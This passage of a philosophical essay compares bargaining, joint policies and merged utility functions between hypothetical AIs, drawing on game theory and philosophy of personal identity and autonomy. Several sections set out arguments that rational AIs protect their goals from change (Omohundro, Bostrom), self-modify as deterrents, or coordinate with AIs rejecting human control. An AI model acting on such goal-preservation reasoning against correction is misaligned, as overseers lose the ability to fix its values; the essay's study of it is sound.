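Merging works better than a joint policy when something comes up that the agreement doesn't cover. The theorem about joint policies applies only to complete policies, and real agreements have gaps. Suppose the two AIs that share the north and the south discover a third region, the east, which can yield either 6 paperclips or 9 thumbtacks a year. A merged AI with equal weights values these options at 3 and 4.5, so it makes thumbtacks. Two AIs with separate values have to bargain over the east, which is one of the burdens Dai expected a merger to remove. Their relative strength may also have changed since the last deal.

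However, the founders of the merged AI decided who would get the east without knowing that it existed. In the first two regions, any weight on paperclips between one sixth and five sixths led to the same output, so the founders had little reason to argue about the exact figure. The dividing line in the east is 0.6, so paperclips get none of it at a weight of 0.59 and all of it at 0.61.

A joint policy could instead include a default for new discoveries, such as making each object in alternate years. The east would then yield an average of 3 paperclips and 4.5 thumbtacks a year, without new bargaining or any change of values. But a simple default won't suit every discovery, whereas a merged utility function can rank any option that the original functions can score.

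### Facing outsiders as one

In the passage on value handshakes that LessWrong quotes, Scott Alexander says another advantage of merging is that the AIs could show any third party "a completely unified front". An outsider can't bribe one half of a merged AI to desert the other, but the merged AI won't necessarily get better terms.

Konrad and Cusack (2014), in *Hanging Together or Hanged Separately*, compare three ways for two buyers to deal with one seller. The seller has an item for each buyer and names a price that they can only take or leave. It doesn't know what the items are worth to them, only that each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyers can answer separately. They can also tie their answers together, so that either one's refusal cancels both deals, as when European Union members had to approve the 2010 rescue of Greece unanimously. Or they can act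 as one, adding up their values and sharing the gain equally. If the two values are independent, these assumptions give the following results:

| How the buyers answer | Price per item | Each buyer expects | Seller expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| separately | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| with a veto each | 0.33 | 0.148 | 0.30 |
| as one agent | 0.41 | 0.137 | 0.54 |

The buyers do better acting as one than answering separately, and better still if they keep separate values and each have a veto. With vetoes, the seller has to lower its price to satisfy whichever buyer is harder to please. But more worthwhile deals also fail, so the seller and the two buyers together get less than under either alternative. If the buyers always value their items equally, the seller goes back to asking 0.50 and the veto gains them nothing.

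Merging can even weaken the parties that merge. If three AIs must agree unanimously on how to divide 90 planets, they might take 30 each. If two of them merge first, there are only two bargainers, who might take 45 each, leaving the merged pair with 45 planets instead of 60. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, derive this loss for situations of pure bargaining and show that joining forces can help in others.

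In *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, Vidal-Puga (2005) argues that partners can lose by joining forces because they trade several rights to make proposals for a single one. He reworks an example in which two partners face a third player. Joining forces raises each partner's expected payoff from 1.22 to 1.25 if they can share what they know, but lowers it from 1.135 to 1.125 if they can't. When the partners keep a right to propose for each member, joining forces benefits them in both cases. A successor that receives all its founders' information is like the partners who can share what they know, but outsiders may not let it make a separate proposal for each founder.

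*Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment* reports a laboratory test in which two players could bargain with a third either separately or as a joint venture. Forming the joint venture made no significant difference to the two players' own payoffs, but it reduced the third player's.

### When an agreement ends or breaks

If a joint policy expires, the paperclip AI goes back to its old project with its old values, and it may need a new deal with the thumbtack AI. What each could get without a deal then matters a lot. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) analysed negotiations that may break down. In their model, when everyone has to consent, a party's expected payoff rises with what it would get after a breakdown. Their experiments with three players supported several of the model's main predictions, but not all.

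Parties with separate values therefore have a reason to spend resources on improving what they could get without a deal. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 planets. Each could hold 20 without a deal, and they split the remaining 60 equally, so each gets 50. If one of them spends 4 planets' worth of resources on weapons that would let it hold 30, it gets 55 and the other gets 45. Subtracting the 4 it spent leaves it with 51, a gain of 1. If both do this, each still gets 50 but has wasted 4. Once the AIs have fully merged their values, neither has a reason to arm against the other.

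A breach, however, is worse for an AI that has changed its values. If the thumbtack AI breaks a joint policy, the paperclip AI can stop making thumbtacks the same day. But if both promised to merge and only the paperclip AI did, the paperclip AI still wants thumbtacks after it discovers the fraud. It might punish the cheat to deter others, but it can't recover its losses by going back to making only paperclips, because it no longer wants only paperclips.

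### Values that would have changed on reflection

People sometimes conclude that they valued the wrong things. Suppose Paul visits a poultry farm a year after he and Victoria agreed on their menu, and decides that she was right about animals. They then agree to stop buying chicken. If they had merged their values before the visit, both would now give half their concern to animals and half to the pleasure of eating meat. Paul might still learn that chickens suffer more than he thought, and his concern for animals would take that into account. But he would have no reason to think it was a mistake to value the pleasure of eating meat as much as he does, and Victoria would have stopped trying to persuade him.

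The veto for earlier values would make this worse. It would protect Paul against threats, but it would also block changes he made to his values after seeing a poultry farm for the first time.

The merged function could allow for reflection if its founders wrote it conditionally. Miller and colleagues mention an AI whose utility function favors one outcome if a mathematical conjecture is false and another if it is true. Settling the conjecture would change the AI's aims in the world, but its utility function could stay the same. Paul's half could similarly go to whatever he would care about after seeing how farms work. But somebody would have to define what counts as reflection, and Victoria might worry about where Paul's reflection would lead.

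A value can also turn out to make no sense. In another example from the paper, an AI wants as many souls as possible to reach heaven, then works out that heaven doesn't exist. If it had already merged half and half with a paperclip maximiser, its half of the merged function would no longer favour any action over any other, and the merged AI would simply maximise paperclips. Under a joint policy, the first AI would still have its share of the resources and could use it for whatever it came to value next.

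A treaty would also suit an AI whose human overseers may still correct its values. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that such an AI can't merge with one that rejects human control. Even if that's right, the two could sign a treaty that reopened the terms after a correction, although the other AI would probably want something in return for the uncertainty.

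## Whether only merging values counts as losing them

A paperclip AI that merges its values with a rival's seems to lose something it would keep under a joint policy, but "losing one's values" can mean at least three things. Less of what the party valued may come about, nobody may be left who values it as the party did, or the party may still hold its values but no longer act on them. These often happen together. For example, when a religion dies out, its temples fall down and nobody believes in its gods or keeps its rules. But a compromise can cause one of these losses without the others.

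### Sixty paperclips and forty thumbtacks

Suppose the two AIs have enough metal for 100 objects and face the same war as before, which would destroy a tenth of everything and which the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Its prospects are as follows:

| Course | Paperclips | Who wants only paperclips afterwards | What guides the paperclip AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, if it wins | 90 | the paperclip AI | its original values |
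| War, if it loses | 0 | nobody | nothing, because its rival has destroyed it |
| Joint policy | 60 | the paperclip AI | the plan, which it follows for the sake of paperclips |
| Rewriting itself with merged values | 60 | nobody | the 60–40 mix |
| Building a merged successor and staying on | 60 | the paperclip AI | its original values, with hardly any power to act on them |

War again gives the paperclip AI 54 paperclips on average. Every settlement in the table gives it 6 more than that, but 40 fewer than it would have made in a universe without the thumbtack AI. If losing a value means getting less of the valued thing, merging utility functions is no more of a loss than a joint policy that produces the same objects.

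The settlements differ in whether any AI still wants only paperclips. An AI that rewrites itself still values paperclips, but it would refuse to make a sixty-first paperclip if that meant making one fewer thumbtack, a trade it would have gladly accepted before the merger. An AI that builds a successor and continues to exist alongside it still wants only paperclips. Merging therefore doesn't have to remove the original values from the world, although in this case they survive only in an AI that has given its resources away.

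Whether an AI's original values still guide its conduct under a joint policy depends on what keeps it to the plan. If it has put a thousand planets in escrow, it runs the thumbtack factories because it would otherwise lose paperclips, so its original values still guide what it does. If the AIs have instead locked their machinery so that it can only carry out the plan, they may keep their original values, but those values have had no effect on their conduct since the day they signed. By this measure, an AI under a locked plan may be worse off than a merged one, in which a concern for paperclips still helps to settle each new question. An agent can act for somebody else's goal without this kind of loss. On Pettit's account of Sen, for example, Paul takes up Victoria's goal for one dinner and is free to drop it afterwards.

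Miller and colleagues give an odd example in which an agent gets more of something made by coming to disvalue it. A paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it. It visibly alters its utility function so that green paperclips cause it enormous harm, and the enemies respond by making green paperclips. This makes its future self miserable but advances its original goal, which was to have more paperclips of any colour.

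### Why a rational agent would protect its goals

A well-known argument holds that an intelligent agent would avoid changing its values. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, including a tendency to preserve their utility functions. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would spend the rest of its existence working against what it now wants, so an agent that can foresee this has a strong reason to protect its goals.

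Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the same tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. The argument applies only to final goals, since intelligent agents change their means of pursuing those goals all the time.

The argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its current values. Everitt and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a chess-playing AI that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that gives everything the highest possible score. If the agent scores each future by the utility function it will have then, typing the command is an optimal choice, even if it never wins another game. An agent that foresees the effects of the change and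 scores them by its current utility function does not type the command, because its future self would play worse chess.

The same example shows why merging can't be defended on the grounds that the merged AI will be content with its 60–40 mix and glad that it merged. The chess AI would be just as content after typing the command, so an agent's satisfaction with its new values is no evidence that the old ones suffered no loss.

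Everitt and colleagues prove that the more careful kind of agent makes only harmless changes to itself. The proof assumes that an agent's changes to itself do not affect what it observes, but this assumption fails in a negotiation. The thumbtack AI makes peace because the paperclip AI has changed itself, and would otherwise have attacked.

Both Omohundro and Bostrom make room for such cases. Omohundro lists three exceptions. An agent might have a strange utility function that refers to itself, or might delete parts of its function that take up a lot of storage and will probably never matter. The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is an agent that adds a costly desire for retribution and shows it to a possible attacker as a deterrent. Bostrom's similar list includes a verifiable desire to keep one's word, which Miller and colleagues also propose. Bostrom adds that others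 may have preferences about an agent's goals, which gives the agent a reason to satisfy those preferences. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) argues that an agent will not choose to change its utility function, and cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's similar result for a self-rewriting program called a Gödel machine. But a Gödel machine can make a rewrite once it proves the rewrite useful by its present utility function, and a merger that raises expected paperclips from 54 to 60 could pass that test.

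The argument for protecting goals therefore doesn't rule out merging, but it is a reason to prefer a joint policy that would achieve as much, because changed values carry a risk of their own. Suppose enforcing the joint policy uses up 3 of the paperclip AI's 60 paperclips, leaving 57. A merger needs no enforcement but creates a chance, p, that the merged AI will later bargain all its paperclips away, as the two allies did when they met a third AI. The merger is then worth 60 × (1 − p) paperclips, which is more than 57 only if p is below 5 per cent. An AI should therefore change its values only if its partner won't accept an arrangement that sacrifices less by the AI's original values.

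### Whether approval by the old values settles the matter

If the paperclip AI agrees to merge because it expects more paperclips as a result, it is natural to say that the merger is no loss by the standard of its original values. Miller and colleagues argue that a rational AI should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to do better by its current one.

Merging changes an agent's values even when its original utility function recommends the merger. The merged agent would keep making thumbtacks even if its partner vanished, and an agent whose deepest goal was still paperclips would not. This rules out the view that the agent's true function was always a larger one that included an instruction to merge when merging serves its goal. Some people would still say that an agent willing to trade its goal away can't have been fully devoted to it.

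An AI's approval of a merger is also based on what it expects at the time of the deal. An AI that values paperclips can merge for good reasons and still end up with none. The gamble was worth taking by its old values, but the outcome is bad by those same values, and after the merger there may be no agent left that holds them and could object.

The AI's approval also depends on its alternatives. An AI that expects 54 paperclips from war approves of a merger that yields 60, but it would approve of 25 if it expected only 20 from war. Miller and colleagues note that a credible threat could push an AI into changing its utility function and leave it worse off than if nobody had threatened it. The change would still pass their test, because refusing would be worse. Approval shows that the merger was the paperclip AI's best available option, but not whether the AI was wronged or whether something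 of value was lost that can't be measured in paperclips.

### Integrity

Most people would feel that Victoria lost something if she stopped caring about animals, even if animals did better as a result. Bernard Williams gave the best-known philosophical defence of this kind of feeling in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In his example, George, a chemist with a family to support, can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he strongly opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total good they produce, would apparently tell George to accept. Williams objected that George's convictions are what his life is about. He thought it absurd, and an attack on George's integrity, to ask him to set them aside whenever other people's projects mean that doing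 so would produce more good.

George's position resembles that of a party to a joint policy. He would work at the laboratory and slow the research down, but he would detest the work. Merging would be more like taking a pill that made him partly favor the weapons, so that he could do the job with a clear conscience. Williams's objection applies to the job with or without the pill, because either way George no longer lives by his own convictions. The pill still seems worse, because a George who hates the weapons might one day resign, and he at least knows what the job is doing to him.

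Luban (1985), in *Bargaining and Compromise*, finds a similar loss in ordinary legal settlements. Someone who goes to court may lose the case but keeps their principles intact, while someone who settles treats those principles as interests to bargain over and may "emerge compromised", shaking hands with an opponent they despise. Yet an environmental group that refuses partial protection for a wilderness may get none. Luban calls this the paradox of compromise, because commitment to a principle means trying to see it realised, which in practice usually means giving part of it up.

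Luban's main example is a nation in which half the people believe in distribution according to need and half in distribution according to work. They agree to pay people for their work and to top up the income of anyone whose work doesn't cover basic needs. Everyone accepts this principle, but nobody believes it. Luban worries that bargaining gives people good reasons to accept a principle without giving them any reason to think it true. If the two halves merged their values, everyone would believe the principle, but they would believe it because it had ended a quarrel, and they would still have no reason to think it true.

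### Conserving values as one conserves a statue

Integrity is about the person who holds a value. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gives a different reason to resist a merger, that a valuable thing deserves protection as the particular thing it is. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping what has value even when something of greater value could replace it. In a passage quoted in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021), Cohen considers someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Such a person treats the first statue as a mere container for beauty. According to a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection in which the essay appears, a large enough gain can outweigh the bias.

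Cohen was not writing about changes of values, but one can extend the idea to them. Victoria's compassion for animals is arguably valuable in itself, so there would be some reason to keep it even if a mixture of her values and Paul's would do slightly more good. It is much less clear that an AI's craving for paperclips is worth keeping for its own sake. On this view, merging may destroy something worth keeping in Victoria's case but not in the AI's.

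Nebel raises a problem for Cohen's principle that is more serious for merged values. Suppose All Souls, an Oxford college that Cohen wanted to preserve, started admitting undergraduates, hosted kindergarten birthday parties and became a Christian rock label. As long as the new college had some value of its own, Cohen's principle would give people a reason to preserve it and no reason to restore the old one. Under the same principle, Victoria should not merge her values, but a day after merging them she should protect the merged values from anyone who wanted to change them back.

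Nebel contrasts Cohen's view with Samuel Scheffler's view that people have reason to preserve the valuable things they themselves value, because valuing something partly consists in seeing reasons to look after it. This gives Victoria a reason to preserve her compassion only if she values it as well as the animals. Many people do value something of this kind, and Bostrom allows that artificial agents could too. His example is an agent whose final goal is to become the sort of agent that is motivated by compassion. A merger that weakened such an agent's compassion would be a loss by its own standard, and its utility function could represent that loss.

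Nebel's own proposal ties the reasons for conserving to beings for whom things can go well or badly. If a merger replaced one such being with another, concern for the first would count against the merger. We can't tell from a paperclip maximiser's utility function whether anything can be good or bad for the maximiser itself, as opposed to its goal.

Sass (2021) points out in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that consequentialists, who judge actions by how good their results are, can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating properties such as historical significance as valuable for their own sake. The old statue is then worth more than its appearance alone would suggest. The long history of Victoria's compassion could likewise be counted among the things a merger would lose, and enough rescued chickens would then outweigh that loss.

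### Values that are about the world

The main reply to Williams and Cohen is that values are about the world, not about whoever holds them. The paperclip AI wants paperclips to exist, and it wants someone to value them only as a means to that end. By its standard, 60 paperclips that nobody values are better than 54 that somebody does. If it refused to merge in order to remain a pure paperclip maximiser, it would give up six paperclips for something it doesn't value for its own sake.

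The reply has some force for people too. Suppose someone offered to close every factory farm in the world if Victoria took a pill that made her indifferent to animals. If her concern is for the animals, it is hard to see how she could refuse. Refusing in order to stay compassionate would look self-indulgent. Critics make the same charge against George when he refuses to build weapons himself and lets a more zealous man do it.

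But not all human values are like this. A father who loves his daughter wants her life to go well, and he also wants to be someone who loves her. If a pill would make him indifferent to her, and a stranger promised to look after her slightly better than he could, he would have a reason to refuse the pill that isn't simply vanity, because he also values their relationship. His daughter would probably agree. Loyalty, friendship and some religious commitments are similar.

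The reply therefore works only if a party's values are entirely about outcomes, and not partly about the party itself. For the paperclip maximiser, the disappearance of everyone who wants only paperclips is a loss only if it leads to fewer paperclips. Victoria could consider the disappearance of people with her values a loss in itself, and she would have to ask how much of her concern is for the animals and how much is for remaining someone who cares about them as she does now.

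### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who knows he may lose his values and tries to ensure that they are carried out anyway. A young Russian will inherit large estates in several years. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise that she will never consent, whatever he says later. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that she should regard him as having ceased to exist if he loses them. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document, and she refuses.

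The young man's arrangement is nearly the reverse of the paperclip AI's joint policy. The AI keeps its wish but accepts a plan that limits how far it can act on it. The young man expects to lose his wish and arranges for the land to reach the peasants anyway. The document protects him well if losing a value means that the value no longer has any effect, but it is useless if losing a value means no longer holding it.

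Parfit thought the wife could reasonably see herself as bound to the young man and not to the older one. On his theory, a person's identity over time consists in overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits, and the links can be strong or weak. When the links are weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. Only the earlier self, who received the wife's promise, can release her from it, and he no longer exists.

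In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) replies that this reasoning proves too much. Parfit also holds that nobody can bind another person by a promise. If the middle-aged landowner is a different self, the young man had no right to give away what the older one would inherit. The wife has also had about twenty years to change, so she may no longer be the self who promised. Since marriage rests on vows, she might not even be his wife, and only his wife can revoke the document. Beck adds that the husband has kept many of his memories, traits and projects. If she keeps some of her obligation, he presumably keeps some of his right to release her from it.

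Similar puzzles would arise for a merged AI. Bostrom suggests that for software, which can copy itself and swap memories or bodies, continuity of goals might be a key part of survival. On that view, an AI that rewrites its values comes close to ending its existence, much as the young Russian said he would. But if the merged AI is a new agent, Parfit's principle would also free it from the paperclip AI's promises, including any made to third parties or to its partner in the merger. If it is the same agent with different aims, it has not died and the promises still bind it. Beck's point about partial connection seems the most sensible here. An AI that keeps its memories, its skills and more than half of its old concern has changed a great deal but still exists.

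The nobleman also differs from the merging AI in how his values change. His ideals fade with age and wealth, which he foresees and dreads, whereas the AI chooses its change and knows what it will get in return. This difference may affect whether a change of values counts as a loss.

### Consent when the alternative is war

Consent clearly matters. If the thumbtack AI broke into its rival's computers and rewrote the rival's values, everyone would say the rival had lost them, even if the result were the same 60–40 mix the two might have agreed on. In *The Hour I First Believed*, both AIs agree to merge, but their odds in a war determine the weights. Each agrees because otherwise they would fight, and it might be destroyed.

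Luban describes a simpler bargain with the same structure. Rich and Poor can share $1,000 if they agree on how to divide it. Rich offers Poor $100 and threatens to walk away. Poor needs the money and accepts. Both consented and both gained, yet Luban expects most people to find the result outrageous and calls it economic bullying. The thumbtack AI's 40 per cent share is larger than Poor's, but it also depends on what each side could do to the other.

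Consent under such conditions may still have some value, because almost all bargaining depends on what happens if the talks fail. Miller and colleagues face the problem of telling blackmail from ordinary bargaining when they consider an AI that alters itself so that it will never give in to blackmail. An opponent that refuses to accept less than $80 out of $100 seems close to a blackmailer. An opponent that holds out for $50 seems reasonable, and so does a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. A common test is whether the other side proposes to make someone worse off than they are entitled to be. This works for the barista, who owns the coffee, but it gives no clear answer for two AIs that meet between galaxies that neither of them owns.

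Alexander also mentions a way of setting the weights that would depend less on force, based on a puzzle. God tosses a coin and, when it lands heads, asks you for $5. If it had landed tails, he would have given you $1,000,000, but only if he predicted that you would pay after heads. Most people see no reason to pay once they know how the coin fell, although anyone choosing beforehand would want to be the kind of person who pays. Strong AIs might similarly give weak ones more weight than their power requires, because they would want the same treatment if they had turned out weak. A thumbtack AI that merged on those terms would have less reason to say that its rival had forced it to merge. However, the paperclip AI already knows that it is the stronger one, and if it cares only about the actual number of paperclips, it might refuse to give the thumbtack AI any extra weight.

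Threats can extract a joint policy as easily as a merger of utility functions, so coercion alone does not distinguish the two. An AI that agrees under duress to make thumbtacks can still regard the terms as unjust and look for a way out, but if it is forced to change its values instead, it will soon stop seeing the terms as a burden. This makes a merger more attractive to the party making the threats. It also seems the best reason to treat a forced merger as a graver loss than a forced agreement on actions, at least where the victim is someone whose judgement matters.

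### Knowing what one gives up, and getting it back

Consent to a merger also depends on understanding one's own values. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to work out exactly what its goals are before it modifies itself, because a small mistake could make it behave badly, by its current standards, forever after. A paperclip maximiser with an explicit formula knows exactly what it would give up in a merger. People seldom know their own values this well, which Bostrom suggests is partly why they often seem content to let them drift. If Victoria believed that she cared only about animals' pain, she might agree to a merged function that left out their freedom to roam, and never learn that she had cared about that too. An AI whose values are spread across a neural network is more like Victoria than like the paperclip maximiser in this respect.

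Making the merger reversible could reduce what an AI loses by merging, but it would also make the merger less useful as a commitment. The merged AI would not want its old values back, so someone else would need the power to restore them, and the AI's partner would trust a reversible merger less. An AI that wants a way out would usually do better to negotiate a joint policy with an expiry date.

### The history of a value

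Some philosophers hold that whether a value is a person's own depends on how they came to have it. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) proposes, roughly, that people are autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. They must also be reasonably clear-headed when they reflect, and nothing may have interfered with their ability to do so. A woman who got her taste for cigarettes from advertising, and who would have resisted had she noticed it developing, is not autonomous with respect to that taste.

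The paperclip AI appears to pass Christman's test, since it studied the merger in advance and went ahead. The main objection to the test is that the process being judged may have shaped the person judging it. Someone raised to be obedient may see nothing wrong with an upbringing that taught obedience. Similarly, the merged AI approves of its history, but its approval comes from the values the merger gave it. Asking the AI before the change would be safer, but even then its answer would reflect the threat of war.

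Alfred Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), judges a change of values by how it happened and doesn't rely on whether the person endorses it. In his example, Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher, and her colleague Beth is just as able but has other interests. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth values like Ann's overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and, on reflection, endorses her new devotion. Mele argues that she is still not autonomous with respect to it, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control her mental life and left her unable to shed her new values.

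Rewriting a utility function bypasses the agent's reasoning in much the same way, because nobody persuades the paperclip AI that thumbtacks are worth having. But Mele makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves, so a voluntary merger would not count as brainwashing. A merger under threat is harder to classify, because the AI arranged it, but only to avoid something worse.

The chief objection to Mele comes from philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt, who think that what matters is how people's desires fit together now and whether they wholeheartedly identify with them. Ann's devotion also began with causes she didn't choose, such as her parents and teachers. If she and Beth now think and feel alike, it seems strange that only Ann governs herself. The objection is more pressing for a jointly built successor, which never had earlier values for anyone to bypass. If anyone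 has lost values in that case, it is the founders, and if the successor's 60–40 goal is not its own, it is hard to say what goal would be.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) deals with people who stop wanting what they can't have. In the fable that gives the book its title, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation and argues that it undermines autonomy because it happens without the person's awareness. He contrasts it with character planning, in which people deliberately try to change what they want.

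An AI that can't have a universe of paperclips ends up not wanting one after a merger. By Elster's distinction, this is character planning rather than sour grapes, because the AI knows what it is doing and why. Sour grapes, in which preferences adapt unnoticed, is more likely under an agreement on actions. After ten years of Monday lentils, Paul may tell himself that he never much liked chicken. Experiments in which people argued against their own opinions suggest that some drift like this is possible. A person could then lose their original values under a joint policy without ever agreeing to it, while a merger changes them openly and on stated terms. A paperclip maximiser that guards its utility function would not drift in this way, but people do, and AIs that keep learning from their own actions might.

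Martha Nussbaum and others object that adjusting one's desires to what is possible is often sensible. If a short person who once dreamed of playing professional basketball gradually stops wanting to, their autonomy is not harmed, even if they never notice the change. The same process can lead a woman to stop wanting an education because nobody will let her have one, so Nussbaum relies on a view about what people are entitled to in order to distinguish the two cases. If that is right, whether Paul has lost anything depends on whether he had a good claim to the chicken, and whether the thumbtack AI has lost anything depends on whether 40 per cent was a fair share.
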